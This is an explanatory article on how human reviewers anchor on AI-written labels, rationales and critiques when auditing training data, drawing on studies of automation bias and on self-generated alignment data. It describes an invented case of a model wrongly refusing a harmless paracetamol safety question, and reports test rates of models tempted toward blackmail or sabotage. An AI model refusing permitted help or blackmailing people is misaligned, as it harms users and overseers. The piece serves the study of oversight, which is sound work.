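# Anchoring of human reviewers on AI-written labels, explanations and critiques

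## What is a human audit of AI-written training data, and what can anchor it?

In a human audit of AI-written training data, people check examples that a language model has written. Reviewers read an example, decide whether its label or text is right, and approve or change it, often while they can see the AI's own answer. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgements shift towards a value they have seen first, an effect called anchoring. Researchers have since found related habits in people who get advice from machines in simulated cockpits, medicine and data labelling. The problem is most serious when a model writes the data that will teach it, or its successor, how to behave, because the audit may then be the only step that includes a judgement other than the model's.

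### How a model writes its own alignment data

Alignment data are examples that teach a model how to behave, such as what to refuse, how to answer someone in distress, and when to defer to the people in charge. Developers used to rely on tens of thousands of human labels for this. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced many of those labels with a model's own output. They gave the model a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour, then told it to critique its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen and to rewrite the answer in response. After several rounds of this, they trained a model on the rewritten answers.

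The other half of the method produced preference labels. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model picked the one that better fitted a principle. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these picks about harmlessness and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a reward model, which scores outputs, on this mixture and used its scores to guide the rest of the training. No person labelled any answer as harmful. The researchers did read samples of the critiques, and reported that these "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. A poor explanation can therefore accompany a decent result, which is a problem for a reviewer who uses one to judge the other.

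The loop remains in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude uses its constitution (a long statement of the values the company wants it to have) to write conversations, answers and rankings of answers, all of which can train later versions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the steps for one such dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas:

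1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user faces a hard problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review that draft and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with extra instructions that encourage the constitution's values.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it.

Step 6 accounted for most of the improvement. With it, the trained model misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios that tempted it towards acts such as blackmail or sabotage. Without it, the rate was 19%. If a rewrite can improve the next model that much, a mistaken rewrite can presumably also make it worse.

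### What the audit is for

Audits are used for correction and measurement. Reviewers find and fix bad items, and they check a sample so that the developer can infer how often the model errs across the whole dataset.

A small human audit can measure how accurate a model's labels are. If a share θ of the labels is right, and the developer wants a standard error of τ, a simple random sample needs about θ(1−θ)/τ² human checks. For a model that is right 90% of the time and a standard error of two percentage points, that is 225 checks, however large the dataset is. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated such audits on exam questions with known answers. They grouped the questions by model confidence and divided 200 checks among the groups in proportion to their size. This estimated one model's true accuracy, 80.5%, with a typical error of about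 2.5 percentage points.

Correcting errors and measuring the error rate call for different samples. For correction, it makes sense to have reviewers check items that look likely to be wrong, such as those on which the model reported low confidence. An error rate computed from those items alone would be a biased estimate for the whole dataset, and, as Choi and colleagues point out, concentrating on them under-represents the mistakes a model makes confidently. To measure the error rate, the developer needs a random sample, or one drawn by a known rule that the developer can correct for.

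Both jobs also take the reviewer's verdict as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which covers AI models that grade other models' answers, defines true accuracy by human judgement and estimates an AI judge's error rates from items that people have also labelled. A label treated as the truth in this way is called a gold label. A wrong gold label leaves one bad item in the data when the goal is correction, but it has a wider effect when the goal is measurement, because a reviewer who regularly lets errors pass lowers the estimated error rate for every item that nobody checked.

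### One item, two reviewers

In an invented example, a model writing its own training data produces a question from a person who weighs 45 kilos, drinks wine most evenings and wants to know how many paracetamol tablets they can safely take in a day. The written principle is to withhold information that would help people hurt themselves, and otherwise to give useful health information. The model labels the item "should refuse". Its rationale, the written explanation of why the label is right, is that the user is asking for a toxicity threshold, alcohol raises the danger, and a pharmacist can give personal advice.

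Nothing in that is false, but the question reads most naturally as coming from someone trying not to get hurt, and a refusal leaves that person guessing. Suppose that, after talking it over, the people who wrote the principle would want the model to answer with a clear warning.

A blind reviewer sees only the question and the principle. They have to work out who asks this, what happens if no answer comes, and which half of the principle applies. They write "answer, with a low limit and a warning about alcohol". The software then compares this label with the AI's, finds a mismatch and sends the item to a colleague to settle. The blind reviewer could also have been wrong, but not because they had seen the AI's label.

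A reviewer in a visible audit also sees the label and the rationale, so the task changes from deciding what the model should do to checking whether anything is wrong with the answer given. The reviewer looks for a false statement, finds none, and approves the item in twenty seconds. The refusal goes into the training set, and the audit records another agreement.

A drawback of blind review is that reviewers don't see AI suggestions, which sometimes catch what people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling traits of speakers in several languages, kept the benefits of both blind review and AI suggestions by showing annotators the model's labels only after they had entered their own. The model's labels then revealed examples the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

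### Four names for going along with the machine

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described anchoring as starting from an initial value and adjusting too little. They spun a wheel in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. Volunteers who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who saw 65 gave 45. Paying for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, but an AI's label usually carries some information about the item, so it is not in itself a mistake for a reviewer to move towards the label.

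Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, in place of one's own checking. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study of people overseeing language models, explains how the two can reinforce each other. A reviewer may assume the model is highly competent because someone is paying to have it evaluated, and so start out believing its answer. That belief then affects how they interpret everything they read afterwards. Over-reliance describes an outcome, whatever the reviewer's state of mind. It means following the AI when it is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right.

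With the paracetamol question, an anchored reviewer thinks about the case but starts from "refuse" and moves only as far as "refuse, though politely". A reviewer with automation bias hardly thinks about the case, because the system is usually right. A reviewer with confirmation bias reads closely but selectively, taking "drinks most evenings" as a sign of crisis and overlooking the word "safely". All three over-rely on the AI, and the audit log looks the same in each case.

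To tell automation bias from anchoring, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They counted a case as automation bias when wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate, and found this at a rate of about 7%. They treated anchoring as a matter of degree, modelling each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's. The two categories still overlap, and some researchers class anchoring as a facet of automation bias.

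A percentage can record a partial shift in a reviewer's judgment, but a refuse-or-answer label changes only when the reviewer's decision does. If anchoring lowers a reviewer's confidence that the model should answer from 90% to 55%, the reviewer still writes "answer". Audits of behavioural labels may therefore contain more anchoring than the number of changed labels suggests.

### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

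In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divided automation bias errors into two kinds. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Skitka's experiment put 80 undergraduates through a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Some had an automated aid that announced the events, and they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall,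 about 89 of the 100 compared with 84. An aid can therefore improve average performance while adding errors that people rarely make without it.

The pattern recurs in medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous item. Students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios with no alerts, and in 78% with an alert system that failed to flag it. False alarms led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts. The instructions told students to check every alert against an on-screen drug reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys this and later work, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

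In a data audit, approving the paracetamol refusal is a commission error. A reviewer makes an omission error if the model's critique of its own answer lists two faults and the reviewer fixes both but misses a third that the critique left out. Reviewers also make omission errors when software marks some items as doubtful and they skim the others, missing faults there.

In these experiments, a gauge or a drug reference settled each case. A reviewer of behavioural labels has only a written principle, which they must interpret. This makes checking harder, which seems more likely to strengthen the temptation to defer than to weaken it, but neither experiment tested this.

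### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, supply two measures suited to pre-annotation, the workflow in which a machine proposes labels and people correct them. Each decision falls into one of four cells:

| | AI suggestion is right | AI suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | correct | undercorrection |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | overcorrection | correct |

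The undercorrection rate measures over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate measures under-reliance as the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects.

Accuracy is measured over all suggestions, so it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how the reviewer behaves. Beck and colleagues scored people on seven suggestions, four of them wrong. Someone who accepted all seven would have an undercorrection rate of 100%, an overcorrection rate of zero and an accuracy of 43%. If the same person accepted everything in a dataset where the AI is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be 95%. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that an AI judge which accepts nearly everything looks accurate whenever most answers are right, even though it hardly separates good answers from bad.

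Neither rate identifies a cause, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake without seeing it. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions to compare against. Both rates also require a gold label, which is partly why the team chose a task with objective answers, reading emissions figures out of company reports. For the paracetamol item, the gold label is somebody's considered judgement, and it is worth little if that person saw the AI's label first.

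### Why agreement stops being good evidence

When a reviewer labels an item without seeing the model's label and chooses the same one, two separate readings of the item agree. If the reviewer saw the model's label first, they may have chosen the same label only because they saw it.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, showed how far this can distort an evaluation. They worked with two parsers, programs that map the grammatical structure of sentences, and five students with months of annotation experience. For each of 360 sentences they made three gold standards. In one, a student corrected another student's analysis. In the other two, students corrected the output of one parser or the other. The reviewers did not know where an analysis came from, and the form made them mark their approval explicitly so that they could not wave things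 through. The team then scored both parsers against all three standards, counting the percentage of words with the right link and the right grammatical label:

| Gold standard made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| a person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tied when scored against the human standard. Each won clearly on the standard built from its own output, and both scored higher on either machine-based standard than on the human one. About a third of their apparent errors disappeared because reviewers had started from a parser's answer. The extra agreement did not reflect better labels. Where the standards differed, a student who had not worked on the sentence preferred the human-based version in roughly 57% to 64% of cases. The human standard was also subject to anchoring,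 since its reviewers began from another person's analysis, but that analysis did not come from a system under test.

Adding reviewers does not fix this if they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may then overstate quality, and cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic after pre-annotation than when people worked alone. Two visible reviewers who both approve the paracetamol refusal agree perfectly, whether or not the refusal was right. Berzak and colleagues could at least ask another trained student which analysis was better under a shared set of grammatical rules. Rules for how a model should behave are seldom that firm, so a project may have little besides agreement to report as its measure of quality.

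## How far does a suggested label move the person checking it?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared the labels that groups chose for the same items with and without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, on a task that calls for interpretation. Groups working unaided chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, while groups that saw the suggestions chose more than 80% of them. Studies of tasks with more clear-cut answers have found smaller effects, in one case with no loss of accuracy, so a suggestion's influence seems to depend on how easily reviewers can check it for themselves.

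### Labelling conversations with and without GPT-4's suggestions

The material came from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about the COVID-19 pandemic and people's decisions on vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook for it, a list of 20 labels with definitions. Some labels named an influence on a health decision, such as family or an employer, and others named an emotion or an unmet need. Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotes, had GPT-4 label them from the codebook, and asked five online workers to tick every label that applied to each quote. The workers did this in one of four conditions:

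- They saw only the quote and the answer options.
- They also saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text under the quote, headed "Suggested tags".
- They saw the same line with a heading that disclosed that the tags came from AI.
- They saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

The team repeated the plain-text condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and once with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, using a 41-label codebook. The preprint reports 410 annotators in all, but Schroeder and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings reports 350. The details below come from the preprint.

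A label counted as a group's decision if at least three of its five members ticked it. For each New York quote, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the group had also chosen, then repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds.

| People who had to tick the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
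| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Of the three ways of showing suggestions, highlighting labels in advance produced the highest rate of unanimous acceptance, 38%. Disclosing that the labels came from AI seems to have made little difference, since majorities accepted at least 81% of them in every format and people rated them about equally helpful. In groups that saw Llama's suggestions, majorities accepted a smaller share, 65%.

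Majority voting makes a suggestion's effect on individuals look larger than it is. Suppose five people decide independently, and each has a 45% chance of ticking a label that GPT-4 proposed. At least three of them will tick it about 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will tick it 84% of the time. A 25-point shift in individuals can therefore become a 43-point shift in the group's decision, though real quotes vary too much for a single probability to fit every row of the table. Projects use majority votes to cancel out individual mistakes, which works when people make different mistakes, but voting amplifies the effect of a suggestion that everyone sees.

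The overlap measure also covers only the labels GPT-4 proposed, so it would not change if people overlooked a theme because GPT-4 had not listed it.

A manager would not have spotted the suggestions' influence from people's speed or confidence. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of between 66 and 79 seconds on a quote, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, which saw none. The extra time may simply reflect an extra question, which asked them to rate the suggestions. In a survey afterwards, they also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community than the control group did.

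Schroeder and colleagues also mixed in test questions, using quotes on which almost all of an earlier group had agreed. About 12% of the answers were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. Such questions can identify people who are not reading, but not careful readers who were swayed by a suggestion on a quote that is hard to label.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Confidence rose here too, whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference rating for the publisher. Auditors who ask reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about whether the AI misled the reviewers.

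### How a score can rise when the model has not changed

Labels that people have checked often become the gold labels against which a developer scores the model. Schroeder and colleagues tested what happens if the model's own suggestions have influenced them. They used the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the gold standard confirms, and recall is the share of the gold standard's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

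F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. An equivalent formula that is easier to use with counts is twice the number of items on which the model and the gold standard both have the label, divided by the number of times the model used the label plus the number of times the gold standard did.

GPT-4 had an average F1 of .47 across the 20 labels when it was scored against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and .79 when it was scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were identical in the two comparisons. Llama's average rose similarly, from .44 to .79, when the gold labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer would probably keep human labellers on the project after seeing a score of .47, but might well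 decide they were no longer necessary after seeing .79.

For example, the label "Basing decisions on data" applies when a speaker mentions considering data, research or evidence in deciding whether to get vaccinated. By majority vote, unaided reviewers applied it to 4 of the 200 quotes, and reviewers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score for the label was .36 when measured against the first group's labels and .81 against the second's. The other counts in the table below are inferred from these four figures, as the whole numbers that reproduce both F1 scores.

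| | Gold labels from unaided people | Gold labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes to which the majority gave the label | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes to which GPT-4 gave it | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes to which both gave it | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 4/18 = 22% | 15/18 = 83% |
| Recall | 4/4 = 100% | 15/19 = 79% |
| F1 | .36 | .81 |

GPT-4 badly overused this category when judged against the unaided gold labels, with 14 of its 18 uses mistaken. Only three were mistaken when judged against the influenced labels. The choice of labels would also change a study's conclusions. Evidence was the rarest of the three internal motives for vaccination in the unaided labels, but it was as common as the wish to get back to normal in the influenced ones.

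The influenced labels may have been better. People had to choose from 20 options, agreement between them was low to moderate even before the experiment, and some may have forgotten that a label about data existed. In that case, a suggestion would have reminded them of one they would have accepted on reflection. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert judgment on each quote, so they could show that the suggestions changed people's labels but not that the changes were mistakes. The higher score isn't evidence of improvement either, because it would also rise if people accepted bad suggestions.

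The size of the inflation varied a lot between labels. GPT-4 already scored .81 on quotes about life after the pandemic, and .81 again on the influenced labels. The largest rise, from .20 to .76, was for a label about health education and support from community organisations. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such a low starting score may mean GPT-4 was applying a different concept of health education from the one people had in mind. If so, reviewers who accepted its labels were adopting its concept. This seems the most worrying possibility for alignment data, where a dataset may depend on words like "harmful" or "manipulative". A model that applies a slightly odd definition of manipulation could propose labels that are consistent with one another and individually plausible, and reviewers might approve them without noticing that the word's meaning had changed.

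GPT-4's and Llama's labels also resembled each other more than either model's resembled people's. Llama's average F1 was .62 against GPT-4's labels and .44 against unaided human labels. Gold labels influenced by one model may therefore inflate other models' scores as well. Schroeder and colleagues did not score Llama against labels influenced by GPT-4. But in an earlier experiment by Berzak and colleagues, each of two grammatical parsers scored higher on labels made by correcting the other's output than on the human standard, which suggests that Llama would also have scored higher on GPT-4-influenced labels than on unaided human ones.

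### Anchoring on grammar software

Berzak and colleagues ran that experiment in 2016, years before chatbots were widely used. Their reviewers saw only a column of grammatical codes, with no explanations. The effect also appeared in a simpler part of the same task, marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. When the team scored each tagging program against labels made by correcting that program's own output, nearly half of its apparent errors disappeared.

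Many projects had adopted the practice of correcting a program's output because of a 1993 experiment by the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English. According to Berzak and colleagues, annotators in that experiment agreed on 92.8% of word categories when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The builders concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate. Berzak and colleagues, who also gave the from-scratch annotations a round of review, found that correcting was less accurate.

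When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one of the two parsers produced, and the human-based standard gave a different answer, judges preferred the human-based answer about 78% to 81% of the time. When both parsers had produced the analysis, judges preferred the human-based answer 52% to 58% of the time. Most of the harm thus came from reviewers approving mistakes specific to one parser. Agreement between two language models may be a weaker safeguard than agreement between these parsers, which had different designs, because language models trained on much the same text may share more of their mistakes.

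A later experiment on Czech grammar found that a parser's suggestions influenced annotators without making them less accurate. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, gave four annotators eight texts of 1,250 words each. For every text, two people corrected the parser's output and two started from scratch, and each pair alternated between the methods so that differences in skill or practice would not favour either one. Without any other help, people who corrected the parser got both the link and the grammatical label right for 95.0% of words, compared with 94.5% for people who started from scratch, a difference about the size of the margin of error. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

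Annotators who corrected the parser's output agreed with each other more on grammatical labels than those who worked from scratch, with a Cohen's kappa of .99 compared with .96. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to the parser's influence. That influence did no measurable harm, perhaps because the parser was good enough that following it led to few mistakes. It got about 91% of words right on a standard test, though it did somewhat less well on the texts in the experiment. The parsers that Berzak and colleagues used were right about 82% of the time by their human standard, on essays by learners of English that contained grammatical errors.

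The Czech gold labels also deserve some trust, because the people who set the annotation rules settled every disagreement among the four versions of a text. If both reviewers accepted an error from the parser, it would normally have shown up as a disagreement, since the other two annotators had not seen the parser's answer. This check would have missed an error only if all four people made it.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

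Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. In their study, 2,784 online workers in the United States each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The wrong figures imitated kinds of errors that language models had made on the same task.

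Workers caught a miscopied number, such as one with two digits confused, 82% of the time. They caught about 77% of figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or another category of emissions. When a figure looked right but broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen, they caught it only 31% of the time. Each rate comes from very few tables, so the exact percentages would probably change with other examples, but workers caught copying errors far more often than conceptual ones.

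Deference to the AI may not explain the 31%, because workers also did badly on another table where the AI's suggestion was correct. Seeing why it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled it correctly, so nearly four in five overruled the AI when it was right. People who simply deferred would have accepted the figure. More likely, workers compared the number with the table and either skipped or misunderstood the definitions. The experiment can't rule out deference, though, because it had no unaided group for comparison. The wrong refusal in the paracetamol example is also a conceptual error, so reviewers would probably miss it more often than they would a false statement about alcohol.

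Beck and colleagues also tested whether requiring corrections affected vigilance. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. According to the abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". The results are less alarming, because workers who had to type corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that allowed for demographics, attitudes and time spent.

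This still matters for an audit meant to remove bad examples, because many review tools let a person approve an item with one click but ask for a rewrite or a reason when they reject it. The extra effort discourages people from rejecting items they are unsure about, including some that contain errors. Beck and colleagues measured this deterrent on a task where a correction meant typing a number from a table, which takes a few seconds. Writing a better answer to someone in distress takes far longer, so the deterrent could be stronger in alignment work.

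Attitudes to AI mattered more than the changes to the working conditions. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than workers with a favourable view of AI. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall.

The sceptics were more accurate partly because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured reviewers who tended to reject. Suppose a sceptic misses 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast misses 45% and wrongly rejects 25%. On Beck and colleagues' seven items, the sceptic would be right about 68% of the time and the enthusiast 64%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the sceptic would be right 65% of the time and the enthusiast 74%, although the sceptic would still catch more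 of the errors. A developer who picks reviewers by overall accuracy could therefore choose the people least likely to find errors.

The finding about attitudes is also a correlation. Beck and colleagues could not assign people to like or distrust AI, and something else about the sceptics may have made them better at the task. Still, more than half of the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed much like the people with favourable views. An ordinary project would get workers like these. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may miss errors when they evaluate systems themselves. A similar worry applies to a laboratory that relies on its own staff to audit its models' data.

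Two other changes had no clear effect. One was a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, for the most accurate tenth of workers. The bonus was small and most workers could expect not to win it, but the result fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment did not reduce anchoring on a random number. The other was the AI's early performance. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, but the two groups did equally well on the remaining seven tables. Perhaps people judged each table afresh, or arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Reviewers who work with one model for months have far more opportunity to form an impression of it, and we can't learn from a ten-item task how that affects them.

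Review time was little help in finding the errors workers missed. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and took equally long whether their judgment was right or wrong.

### Facts, interpretations and values

The largest shifts come from tasks that depend on interpretation. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) studied social media comments about the housing market. Annotators recorded how concerned each writer seemed, which factors affected the price of housing, and what the writer thought was making things better or worse. They labelled one set of comments without the model's help and corrected a language model's labels on another. When correcting the model's labels, they agreed with one another much more, used the labels in different proportions, and combined them differently.

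The change does not seem to come from the comments, because the model's own labels did not shift similarly. Some of the added agreement could come from practice, since the same people did the unaided round first, but practice less obviously explains why the mix of labels changed. Francis and colleagues conclude that the model's suggestions reduced differences in how people read the comments.

Whether losing those differences matters depends on what caused them. In the Czech experiment, two people who disagreed about a verb could check the rules, and usually one of them was wrong. But when people disagree about how worried a tenant sounds, both readings may be reasonable. If a suggestion leads them to choose the same label, the dataset no longer shows that the comment was ambiguous. Preference labels for a model's behaviour contain both kinds of disagreement, because some reviewers misread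 the principle and others read it correctly but weigh its parts differently.

Not every ambiguous task shows a large shift. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo asked 18 people to mark where events began and ended in videos and to give them labels such as "normal" or "abnormal". When people could see an AI's proposals, they worked 23% faster on average and were more consistent with one another. The average match between their labels and a human consensus was 0.64 with or without the proposals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The AI mainly seems to have standardised where people placed the boundaries. This was a pilot study, and an unchanged average could hide changes on particular clips, but the results suggest that AI proposals can make the mechanical part of a judgement more consistent while leaving the rest largely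 unchanged.

The task in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), labelling hate speech that combines images and text, comes closer to a judgement about values. As a check, annotators labelled 500 new examples without the model's hints. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .57 without hints and .59 with them. After the project filtered the labels, it was .94 in both cases. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect on reinforcing the model's views.

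Those figures are reassuring about consistency, but they don't show whether the hints influenced anyone, since hints can shift all the annotators in the same direction. Detecting a shift would have required comparing the labels with the model's own, or having different people label the same posts with and without hints. The annotators had also worked with the model's hints before, so they might have interpreted the new examples as the model would.

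The experiments suggest that whether a task is "objective" or "subjective" only roughly predicts how strongly a suggested label will influence the person checking it. Every table in Beck and colleagues' task had a correct answer, yet workers' success fell from 82% to 31% when they had to apply a definition to find the error. A suggestion seems hardest to resist, or at least hardest to correct, when nothing on the screen contradicts it. No experiment has tested this by varying only how checkable the answer was. Online workers with a few minutes of instruction labelled the New York conversations, while annotators on an established research project labelled the Czech grammar, so expertise may explain some of the gap between their results.

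None of these experiments asked people what an AI model ought to do. The New York task required interpretation, but its annotators were still describing what a speaker had said. A reviewer of the paracetamol question has only two main options, so a suggestion can't help by reminding them of a forgotten category, as it might have with a list of 20. Reviewers may also have firmer opinions about refusing to help people than about whether a stranger's remark counts as "basing decisions on data", and firm opinions should be harder to shift. But they also have even less to check the suggestion against. When reviewers have no settled view, the New York results are probably the closest available guide. In those results, a majority went along with GPT-4's label more than four times out of five.

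## Does the AI's written explanation help reviewers catch its errors?

In several experiments, an AI's explanations made people more willing to accept its answer even when it was wrong, although an explanation should give reviewers something to check. If a model labels a sentence false and gives its reason, a reviewer can look for a mistake in the reason, which a bare label doesn't allow. Short passages from the original source worked better than explanations. The most detailed evidence comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who separated one AI assistant's output into its parts and tested which of them helped.

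### An AI fact-checker shown in layers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Workers saw the user's prompt and the full response along with the target sentence, and could research the sentence online. Three raters trained in fact-checking decided the gold label for each of the 1,918 sentences by majority vote.

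The team then built an AI fact-checker from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

Over the whole set, the AI judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, and individual workers judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to compare ways of showing the AI's work, because a developer with limited human labour would want people to check them.

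They divided workers into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and the others saw some combination of these layers:

- **Search results:** the AI's search queries, with links and snippets from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotes the AI had selected from those pages, usually a couple of sentences long and always verbatim. Everyone who saw evidence also saw the search results.
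- **Reasoning:** a list of the claims in the sentence, with a short account of how the evidence bore on each.
- **Judgement:** the verdict, "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- **Confidence:** a percentage, with a word such as "low".

One group instead saw a debate made of two full outputs with opposite verdicts. Every assisted group was told that the AI could be wrong and that they should use its information only as far as they thought it valid.

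### Quotes helped, but verdicts with reasons hid errors

The table shows how often individual workers were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences, on which the AI's true error rate was 39.5%. The last column gives the AI error rate that an auditor would report if they used the workers' ratings as gold labels. That column and the 45% are inferred from Jain and colleagues' other figures.

| What workers saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI error rate an audit would report |
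|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 42% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 38% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 26% |

Evidence helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and a judgement helped even more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, workers who saw them did significantly worse than unassisted workers. Adding the confidence score gave similar results, and workers were 84% accurate when the AI was right.

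The AI was right about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong about 111. Compared with unassisted workers, those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement would get about 25 more of the 169 right but catch about 18 fewer of the 111 errors. Their overall accuracy would be slightly higher, so a project that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the drop in errors caught. An audit based on their ratings would put the AI's error rate at 26%, about a third below the true rate of 40%. The unassisted workers' estimate of 42% is close to the truth partly by luck, because they missed many of the AI's errors but also disagreed with many of its correct verdicts.

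It is less clear which part of the AI's output caused the harm. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw only its judgement did somewhat worse than unassisted workers, as did workers who saw reasoning without a judgement, but both differences could have been due to chance. Workers did clearly worse only when they saw a judgement with apparent support. A confidence score was enough, even though it never exceeded 62% on these sentences.

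The evidence for harm from showing the AI's reasoning and judgement is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The drop in accuracy when workers saw both for a wrong verdict would be very unlikely by chance (p < .001). The overall benefit of quotes was less certain (p = .023), especially as it was the only significant improvement among nine displays. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, using the AI's verdicts on high-confidence sentences and the majority vote of quote-assisted workers on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the workers had no assistance. However, some of the quote-assisted workers had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the improvement.

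Workers who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from working alone. The debate neither helped them when the AI's main verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They may have ignored the debate, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. Jain and colleagues also note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides.

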